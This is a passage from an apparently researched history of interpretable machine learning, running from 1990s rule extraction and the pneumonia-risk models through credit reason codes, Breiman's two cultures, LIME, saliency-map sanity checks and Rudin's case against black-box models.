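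Craven thought both approaches had serious drawbacks. A program that writes rules for every hidden unit produces more rules for a larger network, even if the network's computation is no more complicated. Methods that worked on any network, such as Thrun's, tended to handle large problems badly, while the efficient ones often required a special network design or training method. Craven objected that such requirements avoid the problem, because people want to explain the network that learns the task best, and a network trained to be easy to read may learn something else. He designed his own program to address both complaints. In 1998 Tickle and colleagues observed that most work had still focused on extracting rules from feedforward networks, in which signals pass only from input to output.

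Accuracy and fidelity are easy to calculate, but comprehensibility depends on the reader. Towell and Shavlik called it "an ill-defined concept" and measured it by counting rules and conditions. Craven counted tests and the features mentioned in them, assuming that people find shorter descriptions easier to understand. That assumption is reasonable, and both studies cited psychological research to support it, but neither tested what biologists or doctors could do with the rules.

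How TREPAN's trees compare in size with C4.5's can depend on what one counts. For promoters, TREPAN's trees had 11.7 tests on average and C4.5's had 7.0. But each TREPAN test could contain many conditions, so its trees mentioned features 105.5 times, about 15 times as often as C4.5's 7.0. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees were smaller by both measures. Neither measure shows whether a biologist would rather read one test with nine conditions or nine tests with one condition each, or whether the conditions make sense together. Michie's ultra-strong criterion, which requires that people perform better after studying what a program has learned, would have measured comprehensibility more directly.

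### Whether short rules always exist

A better algorithm could not have removed all of these compromises, partly because of the time it takes to check a rule. A single unit can compute "and", "or" or "not", so a network can represent any logical formula. Checking the rule that such a network never outputs 1 means finding out whether any combination of inputs makes the formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. A program that could quickly check any rule against any network could therefore solve every case of this problem quickly. Nobody knows a method that solves every case without the time growing explosively as the formulas get larger, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

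Craven did not let TREPAN use the same feature in more than one M-of-N test on a branch, because the program might then have had to solve a hard satisfiability problem to generate a case that passed all the tests. Satisfiability is hard in the worst case, but a particular network may be much easier to deal with. Thrun reported that his program converged reasonably fast in all his experiments.

The rules may also be too long to read, even if a program can find them. Rumelhart and colleagues had trained networks to detect whether an odd number of inputs was on, using as many hidden units as inputs. Changing any one input reverses the answer, so each if-then rule has to mention every input and covers only one combination. Describing a network with 20 inputs and 20 hidden units would take 524,288 rules, each with 20 conditions.

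Yet "an odd number of inputs is on" is a short and complete description of the same network. The length of a description depends on what the rules can express. The second MONKS problem puts a robot in the class if exactly two of six conditions are true. This takes 15 ordinary if-then rules with six conditions each, but only one rule if rules can count conditions: at least two are true, and not at least three. A program can use only the kinds of rules its designer provided, so if a network had learned a pattern that suited neither if-then rules nor counting, all four methods would describe it at length or only roughly.

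Thrun went further and questioned whether there would ever be a way to turn arbitrary networks into rules that were both accurate and compact, writing that "neural networks are their own best description". If that were true of the networks people use, the transfer claim would hold, and no extraction program could change that. But his doubt concerned arbitrary networks, and Craven's results suggest that some useful ones are fairly simple over the inputs they usually receive. A tree with 11 tests agreed with the heart-disease network on 96% of patients. That may be enough to teach someone what the network had learned, but the other 4% might include the cases that matter most to someone relying on the network.

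### After the 1990s

The idea of using only a network's answers lasted longer than the others. Duch advised readers who wanted rules from a well-performing black box to query it as TREPAN does. He doubted that people had used validity-interval analysis much, because it gave too many rules and they were too specific. In 1999, Schmitz, Aldrich and Gouws published ANN-DT, a related program that also learned a tree from a network's answers but made up its cases near the training data. LIME, a popular method from 2016, fits a simple model to an opaque model's answers around a single case.

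All four methods also depended on inputs that meant something to a person. People can follow a rule about the letter at one position in a stretch of DNA, or about how a member of Congress voted, because they understand the inputs. Fewer rules or better proofs would not make rules about photographs readable, because even a perfectly faithful rule would be about the brightness of particular pixels, which no one could connect with what the picture shows.

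Research on rule extraction continued nonetheless. The publisher's page for *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* lists 966 works that cite it, some from 2024. Thrun had tried to verify rules one at a time, while users of SUBSET, MofN and TREPAN had to rely on the share of test cases in which the rules and the network agreed. Wurm's 2025 work addressed how to verify whole sets of rules.

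## 1990 to 2015: opaque models in medicine, lending and safety engineering

Researchers in the 1990s often blamed opacity for the limited use of neural networks. The most direct evidence for this would be people rejecting an accurate network because they could not interpret it. The best-known such case comes from a pneumonia project at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University.

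### Eight ways to predict death from pneumonia

Doctors have to decide whether a patient with pneumonia needs a hospital bed or can safely recover at home, which costs far less. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) sought a model that would identify low-risk patients. They used the records of 14,199 adults treated at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each record included 46 findings, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers built eight models from 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352, about one in ten of whom died.

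One of the eight was logistic regression, a standard statistical method that, like a neural network without hidden units, adds up weighted findings and turns the total into a probability. Others included a program that learned if-then rules, two methods based on Bayesian networks, and one that looked up the 400 most similar past patients. The neural network had eight hidden units and about 600 weights.

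For this purpose, a model has to be accurate about the patients it classifies as low-risk. The researchers used each model to select the patients most likely to survive, and counted how many of them had died. When they selected about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died, for every model. The network did best when they selected 20%, since only two of those roughly 870 patients had died. But the eight models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other, and Cooper and colleagues calculated that it would take at least 27,000 patients, and often hundreds of thousands, to show that any model really differed from logistic regression.

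*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports a clearer lead for networks. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, and his co-authors compare models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The project's best networks, which learned to predict several related outcomes at once, beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients. On a second data set, they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

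The second data set covered 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, including some treated at home. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, tried eleven models on it, and a network of this kind was the best at predicting death and severe complications. Giving up the network therefore reduced accuracy only a little on the first data set but a good deal on the second.

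### The rule about asthma

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner. One of its rules classed patients as high risk if their systolic blood pressure was below 60. A second program chose which rules to keep, depending on how much more weight was given to missing a death than to raising a false alarm. When the two errors had equal weight, the chosen rules were right for 89.9% of the test patients, but they did so by calling nearly everyone low risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. When missing a death had 30 times the weight, the rules called about 35% of patients low risk, and only 1% of those died. That was about the rate the project's doctors wanted, although overall accuracy fell to 44.6%.

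According to Caruana and colleagues, the program also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would deny asthmatics the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

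The researchers inferred that the network must have learned this pattern because the rule learner had picked it up from the data. They did not find it by examining the network. They knew several ways to repair the network, such as deleting the asthma input or retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they worried about what else it might have learned. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, and the network would recommend sending them home. The team decided to go ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but someone could set its weight for asthma to zero or make it positive.

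The evidence for this well-known story is limited. Both Ambrosino and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues list asthma among the findings they used, but neither paper mentions the rule, so the account rests on what a participant published about two decades later. The project had also not given up on networks altogether. In 2005, Cooper and colleagues, including Caruana, were still estimating how much their best network could improve care and reduce costs, subject to further validation.

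The two papers from the 1990s support the central point. Both warn that every patient in the data had been in hospital, so anyone using the models had to assume that patients who did well there would also do well at home. The researchers therefore saw the general danger before anyone tried a model on patients, and they learned from the rule about asthma that the assumption failed for a particular group.

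The researchers could also have exposed this fault in the network by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in some patients' records and checking whether the predicted risk fell, but only if they had already suspected a problem with asthma. They had found the pattern in the rule learner's output without looking for it.

In a later talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers said they believed the 1990s network had also learned that chest pain and heart disease lower the risk. Nobody had noticed at the time because the rule learner had produced no rules about either. If the researchers were right, a team that corrected the network only for asthma would have endangered patients with chest pain or heart disease.

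### A model people can read and repair

Caruana and colleagues found the other patterns with an additive model. It calculates the log odds of death, the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving:

log odds = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a graph that shows how many points a finding adds or subtracts. A program learns the graphs' shapes by combining many small decision trees, each of which uses only one finding or one pair of findings. This makes the model more flexible than logistic regression, in which each graph is a straight line unless someone divides the finding into ranges by hand. The pneumonia model had a graph for each of the 46 findings and for ten pairs that the program selected from the 1,035 possible.

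Anyone can work out a prediction by adding up values read off the graphs. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% chance of death. If the patient's other graphs add nothing, being 86 adds about 0.35, which raises the chance to about 14%, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about another 1, which raises it to 30%. The effect of one finding does not depend on the others, except in the ten pairs, which a reader can also see. The pair for age and cancer, for example, shows that cancer raised the risk most for the youngest adults.

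The graph for asthma has two positions, yes and no, and it showed lower risk for yes. A person can remove this pattern by setting both positions to zero. Because the program centres every graph so that its average over the training patients is zero, deleting one does not raise or lower the model's predictions overall. A doctor could instead redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk, but would have to estimate by how much, because the data include hardly any asthmatics who went without aggressive treatment.

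Making the repair after training matters because, as Caruana and colleagues point out, removing a finding and retraining the model changes the graphs for related findings. Without the asthma column, for example, the graph for wheezing might show part of the same falsely lowered risk. The same could happen in a neural network retrained without its asthma input, but nobody would see which inputs had picked up the effect.

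The graph for heart rate exposed a fault in the records. It was flat between 40 and 120, where most people's heart rates lie, because the data contained no values in that range. The database recorded both normal and missing heart rates as zero. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain unexpectedly showed lower risk for patients with these conditions, and the researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

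The additive model's readability does not seem to have reduced its accuracy on the pneumonia data. The model had an AUC of 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for boosted trees, a strong but opaque method. The 2015 comparison did not include a neural network. If the 1990s network really beat logistic regression by 0.02, it would have scored about 0.86, roughly the same as the additive model. At least on this data set, researchers in the 1990s had to choose between an accurate network and a readable model because of the methods available at the time.

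The method has limits. In a second study, the researchers predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 findings for each of nearly 200,000 patients. The model matched the best opaque method but had more than 4,000 graphs, too many for anyone to read. The researchers showed the six graphs that contributed most to the risk of each of three patients. That may explain a prediction well, but a dangerous pattern affecting a few patients could go unnoticed among thousands of graphs. The model also needs findings that doctors can interpret. The people who spotted the problems in the pneumonia graphs already knew the story about asthma, and the study did not test whether other doctors would spot them.

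Readers also can't tell from a graph whether a pattern is a fault, because that depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unrepaired model is a good one for a health insurer, who wants to know how patients will fare under the care they normally get. Asthmatics with pneumonia do fare better under that care. The same model needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide who gets that care.

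### The story of the tanks

People also use an older story to warn about opaque networks. In the usual version, researchers trained a network to tell photographs with tanks from photographs without them. It did well on photographs held back for testing but failed on new ones. The photographers had taken the two original sets in different light, and the network had learned to recognise the light. Fraser (1998), who tells the story at length, concludes that once networks are trained, "you have no idea how they arrive at their answers".

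Nobody seems to have traced the story to a documented experiment. A contributor to the online discussion *Detecting Tanks* noticed that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published it twice in the same year, in almost the same words, but called it a "legend" in only one version. He gave no source in either. Mateos (2017) reposted the summary of a collection of retellings, the earliest from 1992. The collector concluded from their contradictions that the story was an urban legend, which had probably started with a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s.

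The blog post *machine learning and unintended consequences* reproduces an email in which Fredkin claimed the story as his own. He remembered a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that could detect tanks. At the end, he stood up and said that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the network might have learned only that difference.

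If his memory was right, the story is based on a real network, but all anyone knows about its fault is that an audience member suspected one. He did so from the photographs, without using the network's weights. The legend is therefore a poor illustration of the harm opacity does, although the error it describes is possible. The Pittsburgh researchers had better evidence, because their readable models did contain the pattern about asthma.

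### Why doctors made little use of networks

Medical researchers took up neural networks in the 1990s despite their opacity. In *Neural Computation in Medicine*, Dybowski counted 2 articles about them in the Medline database for 1990 and 473 for 1998. Doctors debated the black-box problem throughout these years. Hart and Wyatt wrote in 1990 about how to evaluate black boxes as medical decision aids, and in 1995 *The Lancet* published Wyatt's comment "Nervous about artificial neural networks?" Dybowski and Gant later discussed the problem in the introduction to a book on clinical neural networks, which also had a chapter on rule extraction.

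One of the most promising networks diagnosed heart attacks. William Baxt, an emergency physician in San Diego, trained it on half of a group of patients and tested it on the rest. In Baxt (1990), *Use of an Artificial Neural Network for Data Analysis in Clinical Decision-Making*, it correctly identified 92% of the patients who had had a heart attack and 96% of those who had not. Many heart attacks are easy to see on an electrocardiogram, so he also left out the patients whose electrocardiograms showed one. The network still found 80% of the remaining heart attacks.

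Baxt then compared the network with the physicians who were treating the same 331 patients.

| | Heart attacks correctly identified | Other patients correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 77.7% | 84.7% |
| Network | 97.2% | 96.2% |

Taken at face value, these results mean that the physicians missed about 22 of every 100 heart attacks and the network missed about 3. A doctor would need a strong reason to ignore a difference that large. But the study tested at most 331 patients, and its statistics look odd. It gives a 95% confidence interval of 96.2% to 96.4% for the last figure in the table. An ordinary interval would be at least about 4 percentage points wide, so this one cannot reflect the uncertainty from testing so few people. Baxt wrote that the network's value needed confirmation in a larger, prospective study, one that collects its cases after researchers have stopped changing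 the network.

*Prospective validation of artificial neural network trained to identify acute myocardial infarction* (Baxt and Skora, 1996) compared the network with emergency physicians again, this time prospectively. *A neural computational aid to the diagnosis of acute myocardial infarction* (Baxt, Shofer and colleagues, 2002) reported that the network remained accurate when an average of 5% of its inputs were missing, and as many as 35% for some patients. This was a practical test, because emergency staff rarely have complete information. Yet twelve years after the first paper, the 2002 paper still called the network only a "potential" aid.

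Opacity may have contributed to the delay, but these studies do not show that it did, because they only compared diagnoses. Testing whether the network helped patients would have required giving its advice to some physicians and not others, then comparing how their patients did. Cooper and colleagues proposed such a trial for pneumonia, and added that even an accurate model would achieve nothing unless physicians could and would use it.

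Inconvenience was another obstacle, as it had been for MYCIN. Ambrosino and colleagues thought the ideal pneumonia model would need only a few findings and be simple enough for a physician to work out on paper. The project's neural network needed all 46 findings and a computer. One of the Bayesian-network methods led to a model with nine findings and ten numbers, and its error rate was about the same as the neural network's.

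The readable model that was published in a leading medical journal was even easier to apply. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997), in *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, analysed 14,199 inpatients, the same number as in the comparison of eight models, and produced a rule that sorts patients into five risk classes. Michael Fine had worked on both studies. A doctor could have preferred the rule to the network because it was readable, because it needed less information, or because it was easier to check in other hospitals. A short rule offers both explanations and convenience, which the physicians surveyed by Teach and Shortliffe had wanted, so its success is weak evidence of how much opacity alone mattered.

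### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders faced a firmer obstacle, because American law requires them to explain rejections even when people trust their models. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, passed in 1974 and extended in 1976, entitles rejected applicants to a statement of the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

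A traditional scorecard is an additive model that awards points for each fact about an applicant, and the lender approves those who reach a pass mark. The lender can therefore calculate the reasons for a refusal. One acceptable method, described in the official commentary on Regulation B, is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. The pass mark in this invented example is 200.

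| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 75 | 35 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Time at current address | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| Income | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Total | 155 | 205 | 50 |

The lender would report payment history and use of existing credit as the main reasons. Lenders keep a standard phrase, or reason code, for each factor, so a computer can write the letter. The shortfalls add up exactly to the gap between the two totals, so they account for the whole decision.

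A network with hidden units does not add a fixed number of points for each factor. A lender therefore has to choose how to divide the blame for a refusal among the factors, and different choices can put different reasons in the letter to the applicant. One method is to replace the applicant's values with typical ones, one at a time, and see which change raises the score most. Suppose an applicant has missed a payment and used up their credit limit. If the network refuses anyone who has done either, correcting one fact alone leaves the decision unchanged, so the method reports neither as a reason. If it refuses only people who have done both, correcting either fact reverses the decision, and each looks like the whole reason.

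This makes networks harder to use but does not ban them. The law requires the principal reasons for one decision, which is much less than a description of the whole model, and under the commentary a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A letter may satisfy the law by naming "time at current address" without explaining why people who moved recently would be worse risks. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, said in a circular that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. The circular interpreted an existing duty in the Act and the regulation, neither of which makes an exception for complicated models.

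Reason codes protect applicants by showing them what to check. Someone who learns that a missed payment counted against her can look at her credit record and dispute a mistake. Knowing that the model is right about 95% of other people would not help her do this.

### Certifying a network

Engineers who build a railway signal or a fire alarm must convince an assessor that it is safe before it goes into use, and the assessor may never have seen it fail. In 2001 the UK Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, published a report by Paulo Lisboa on the industrial use of neural networks in safety-related systems.

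Software certification usually depends on a specification, a written statement of what the program must do in every situation that matters. Engineers link each requirement to the part of the program that carries it out, and an assessor can inspect that part and ask for tests of it. In a neural network, no group of weights corresponds to a requirement such as sounding the alarm when smoke and heat rise together. Retraining the network to fix a fault may also change any of its other behaviour, so engineers cannot assume that earlier test results still hold.

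Testing alone can support only modest claims. If a system fails in a share *p* of cases, the probability that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, engineers need this probability to be no more than 0.05, which means that

n ≈ 3 / p

About 300 tests without a failure can support a claim that the system fails less than once in 100 cases. A claim of less than once in 10,000 requires about 30,000 tests without a failure. The tests must also resemble the conditions in which the system will be used, and the pneumonia researchers' tests on inpatients did not.

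Ordinary software has the same problem with testing, which is why assessors also want to read the code. Mathematical proof could partly replace reading. Thrun's program could prove that a network obeyed a rule, but somebody had to write the rule first. Engineers could write rules for his robot arm but not for a network that detects people in front of a vehicle, because nobody can define a person in terms of pixel brightness. Networks were attractive for such tasks because nobody could write the specification.

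Engineers can instead certify a simple conventional program that blocks any unsafe action the network proposes before it reaches the machinery. For example, a network might set the temperature of a furnace, while the program shuts off the fuel if the temperature passes a fixed limit. The assessor then needs to understand only the program. This works if a short rule can separate safe actions from dangerous ones, as it can for a furnace. The doctors in Pittsburgh had no such rule for deciding which patients to send home, which is why they wanted a model.

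## 2001 to 2019: from comprehensible models to explainable AI

The Pittsburgh researchers gave up some accuracy for a model that doctors could read. Leo Breiman, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that people who chose models this way had misunderstood what models are for. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), he argued that an accurate model nobody can read may reveal more about the world than a readable one that is wrong.

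### Accuracy first

Breiman divided statisticians into two cultures. Those in the first, which he put at 98% of the profession, assume that a particular kind of equation produced the data and estimate the numbers in it. Those in the second treat the mechanism that produced the data as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts well, including neural networks. Breiman had joined the second group during 13 years as a consultant.

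Breiman objected that conclusions drawn from an equation are about the equation, and apply to nature only if the equation resembles it. The usual checks seldom reveal when it doesn't. He once simulated data with seven inputs and a curved relationship, and the standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. He thought it was better to check how well a model predicts new cases.

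Readable equations can also give conflicting explanations of the same data. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses tell different stories about one event. With 30 possible inputs, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and many of the resulting equations may fit almost equally well but imply that different inputs are important. Opaque models have the same problem. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, changing only the initial weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

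Breiman's preferred method was the random forest, which grows perhaps 100 decision trees and combines their predictions by vote. Each tree is grown from a different random sample of the data, with a random choice of inputs at each split. In one letter-recognition test, a forest got 3.4% wrong and a single tree 12.4%, although on diabetes data the gap was only about one percentage point. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F.

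Breiman argued that people could still learn from a random forest without following its individual trees. A program can measure how much the forest depends on a medical finding by shuffling that finding's values among patients held out of training and counting the extra mistakes the forest makes. Breiman tried this on data from 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, with 19 findings for each.

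| Method | Held-out error |
|---|---|
| Predict that everyone survives | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression, all 19 findings | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression, the two findings it ranked highest | 22.9% |
| Random forest, all 19 findings | 12.3% |
| Random forest, finding 12 alone or finding 17 alone | 14.3% |
| Logistic regression, finding 12 alone | 15.7% |

The logistic regression selected findings 7 and 11, which were worse than useless on their own, so a doctor who read it would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The forest selected findings 12 and 17, which were so closely related that either could replace the other.

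The data set is small, and the forest classified only about eight more patients correctly than logistic regression did. Breiman also chose findings 12 and 17 using data from all the patients, which may have inflated their scores. Still, the results weaken his own view that accuracy and simplicity conflict. A forest that uses only one finding is easy to understand, since anyone can plot its output against that finding, and its accuracy was within about three patients of the full forest's. The full forest was useful here mainly for identifying which findings a simple model could use.

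### The replies of Cox and Efron

The journal printed several replies. David Cox, a statistician at Oxford, accepted that a black box may be best for short-term forecasts of floods or the economy, when conditions stay much the same. But people often want predictions about conditions the data do not cover, such as how many fewer cancers there would be if American doctors cut their use of X-rays by a tenth. Cox thought such predictions became more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed about these cases, but complained that Cox had named only the dullest successes of the new methods.

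Bradley Efron of Stanford pointed out that a post office needs only a program that reads addresses correctly, whereas the doctor who first studied the hepatitis data also wanted to understand the disease. Efron asked in what sense variable 12 or 17 was "important". Breiman admitted that importance had no satisfactory theoretical definition, but argued that people have more reason to believe what a model indicates about its inputs if it predicts well.

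*Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* (2020), a blog on causal inference, interprets both replies as demands for knowledge of causes. In *The Two Cultures*, Kass still objected, 20 years later, that Breiman had put prediction ahead of explanation.

Shuffling the asthma column in the pneumonia data would reveal that a model used asthma to predict survival, but not that asthmatics survived because they received intensive care. Greater accuracy on the same records would not reveal this either. Breiman's argument is therefore stronger for someone looking for leads to investigate than for someone about to change how patients are treated. Even with a readable model, people would have needed to know how hospitals treat asthmatics to identify the cause.

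### A name and a research programme

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues. That paper described a training game for the US Army in which players could ask computer-controlled soldiers after a mission what they had done. Programmers had written the soldiers' behaviour, so the system had more in common with MYCIN than with attempts to explain neural networks.

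Explaining networks became more pressing after 2012, when a network with about 60 million weights and biases easily won a leading contest in labelling photographs. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme called Explainable AI. According to Schwalbe and Finzel, DARPA's account of the programme popularised the term.

DARPA wanted to make models understandable without reducing their performance. It proposed three ways to do this: training networks to form features that people could name, using models that were readable from the start, and fitting a readable model to an opaque one's answers, as TREPAN had done.

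None of this was new, but the programme also made the user's trust an explicit goal. Schwalbe and Finzel describe the aim as increasing trust, but DARPA wanted users to "appropriately trust" their systems. A method that made people more confident in every model, including faulty ones, would fail DARPA's standard. Researchers could no longer judge success by counting rules or measuring fidelity, because the goal concerned what users believed and did.

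### LIME: explaining one answer at a time

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin put the trust claim in the title of their 2016 paper, *"Why Should I Trust You?"* Their method, LIME, explains a single output of any model, using only the model's answers. It works as follows:

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a message or the patches of a photograph.
2. Make many altered copies of the case, each with a random selection of parts removed.
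3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using only a few of the parts.

If f(z) is the opaque model's output for a copy z, g(z) is the linear model's, and D is the distance between z and the original, the program chooses g to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ e^(−D²/σ²) · (f(z) − g(z))²

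The constant σ sets how far the neighbourhood extends. The explanation is the list of chosen parts with their weights in g, positive for parts that favour the answer and negative for parts that count against it.

In one of the paper's examples, a classifier sorted internet messages into those about atheism and those about Christianity, and classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. LIME showed that for one message the classifier had relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the header. "Posting" appeared in about a fifth of the training messages, nearly all of them about atheism. The test score did not reveal this problem because the held-out messages had the same headers. The trust claim is about faults like this one, and with LIME, people could find it without suspecting the headers in advance.

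Unlike rule extraction, the method also made explanations of photographs readable, because it used patches of the image rather than single pixels, and a patch may show an ear or some snow.

LIME explains single predictions instead of pursuing the 1990s aim of describing the whole network. This is much easier because a complicated boundary may be nearly straight close to one case. But an explanation of one loan refusal may not hold for the next applicant, and anyone who wants to learn a general pattern would have to piece it together from many cases. Ribeiro and colleagues added a procedure for choosing a small, varied set of cases to show, but readers still have to generalise from them. LIME's explanations also aren't guaranteed to hold, whereas the rules from Gallant's MACIE, which also explained single conclusions, always held for the unit in question.

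The choice of neighbourhood matters more than it may seem. Suppose LIME tries all four combinations of the two facts about our earlier applicant, that she has missed a payment and that she has used up her credit limit. In the wide neighbourhood below, a copy of her with one fact changed gets half the weight of an unchanged copy, and a copy with both changed gets a quarter. In the narrow neighbourhood, these weights are a tenth and a hundredth.

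| What the network does | Effect of correcting one fact | LIME weight for each fact, wide | LIME weight for each fact, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses people who have done either | 0 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Refuses only people who have done both | 1 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

When a network refuses anyone who has done either of two things and an applicant has done both, correcting one fact at a time reveals neither reason, because the other is still enough to refuse her. An explanation fitted to the network's decisions across a wide neighbourhood of similar cases shows both reasons, but one fitted to a narrow neighbourhood barely shows either. Nothing about the applicant or the network determines which width is right, so two honest analysts could explain the same refusal to her in noticeably different ways.

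### What counts as interpretable

Zachary Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He separated transparency, a property of the model, from explanations that people produce afterwards.

A model could be called transparent because a person can work through all of it in a reasonable time, because each input and weight can be understood separately, or because its training procedure is known to reach a unique solution. A person can work through a small enough neural network in a reasonable time, but not a linear model with thousands of inputs, so Lipton rejected the common assumption that linear models are always easier to interpret than networks. The additive model with more than 4,000 graphs is also too large to work through, although each graph can be understood separately.

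Lipton was just as critical of the word "trust". If it means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model should be trustworthy without any explanation. He suggested that people may also care about which cases a model gets wrong. Someone might hand a task over to a program that fails only where people also fail, because the results would be no worse. Testing can show which cases a model gets wrong without examining how it works internally.

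In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argued that a system needs no explanation if its mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem so thoroughly in practice that they already trust the system. Their examples included sorting post by postcode and avoiding collisions between aircraft. They thought explanation becomes necessary when the problem is incompletely specified, meaning that people cannot write down everything they want from the system and so cannot test for it.

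This is a more precise version of the claim about trust than any from the 1990s. The pneumonia models were good at predicting deaths in hospital, but the doctors wanted to know which patients could safely go home, and testing the models on more hospital patients could not have shown that.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed three kinds of test for explanations. In the most demanding, people use the explanation to do the real task, such as diagnosing patients. A less demanding kind gives people a simplified task, such as predicting what the model will answer for a new input. The least demanding uses no people and measures something like the size of a decision tree. Nearly all the evidence on rule extraction came from this last kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted such measures only where experiments on people had already shown that the measure tracked something useful, and the studies of rule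 extraction had not shown this.

### Pictures that explained nothing

For image networks, the most popular explanation was the saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels the network's answer supposedly depends on. The simplest kind uses backpropagation to calculate, for each pixel, how much the score for a label such as "bird" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Other methods modify this calculation to produce cleaner pictures.

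A TREPAN tree can be checked by counting how often its predictions match the network's. This doesn't work for saliency maps, which make no predictions, and people had mostly judged them by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised a stricter test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

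Maps from the plain calculation and from a method called Grad-CAM did change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation barely changed even after the researchers had randomised several of the upper layers. In a second check, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so there was nothing to learn about birds, and some methods again produced much the same maps.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the failed maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained network. The two looked alike, which explains why people had found the maps convincing. A crisp outline of a bird looks like evidence that the network has detected the bird.

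A saliency map can pass the check by changing when the network's weights change, yet still highlight the wrong parts of the input. Only some saliency methods failed the check. But a doctor shown one of the insensitive maps beside a diagnosis would have had no way to tell that an untrained network would produce nearly the same map.

### Whether to explain opaque models or avoid them

In response to such problems, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, published *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* in 2019. She argued that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to a model, because a completely faithful explanation would be a readable model that did the same job, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which people are affected.

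Rudin also denied that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or blood pressure. She used Breiman's own Rashomon effect to argue against him, reasoning that if a great many different models predict about equally well, some of them are probably simple. For certain high-stakes decisions, she wanted a rule against using an opaque model when a readable one performs as well.

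Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A program from her group found three rules that predicted about as well on data from Florida. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. However, COMPAS is opaque mainly because it is secret, and it may be a simple formula. The comparison is a strong argument against paying for a secret program, but we can learn little from it about neural networks. Both methods are also wrong for about a third of people, so the three rules may have matched COMPAS only because no method could predict much better from these data.

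The medical evidence is more relevant, and it mostly supports her. The additive model for pneumonia was as accurate as the opaque method tested against it. On the hepatitis data, one finding predicted nearly as well as all 19 together. On the Cleveland heart data, ordinary decision trees did badly, but TREPAN found trees nearly as accurate as the network. In the last two cases, though, people found the simple model with the help of an opaque one, and a rule against using opaque models should still let people train them to find simpler ones.

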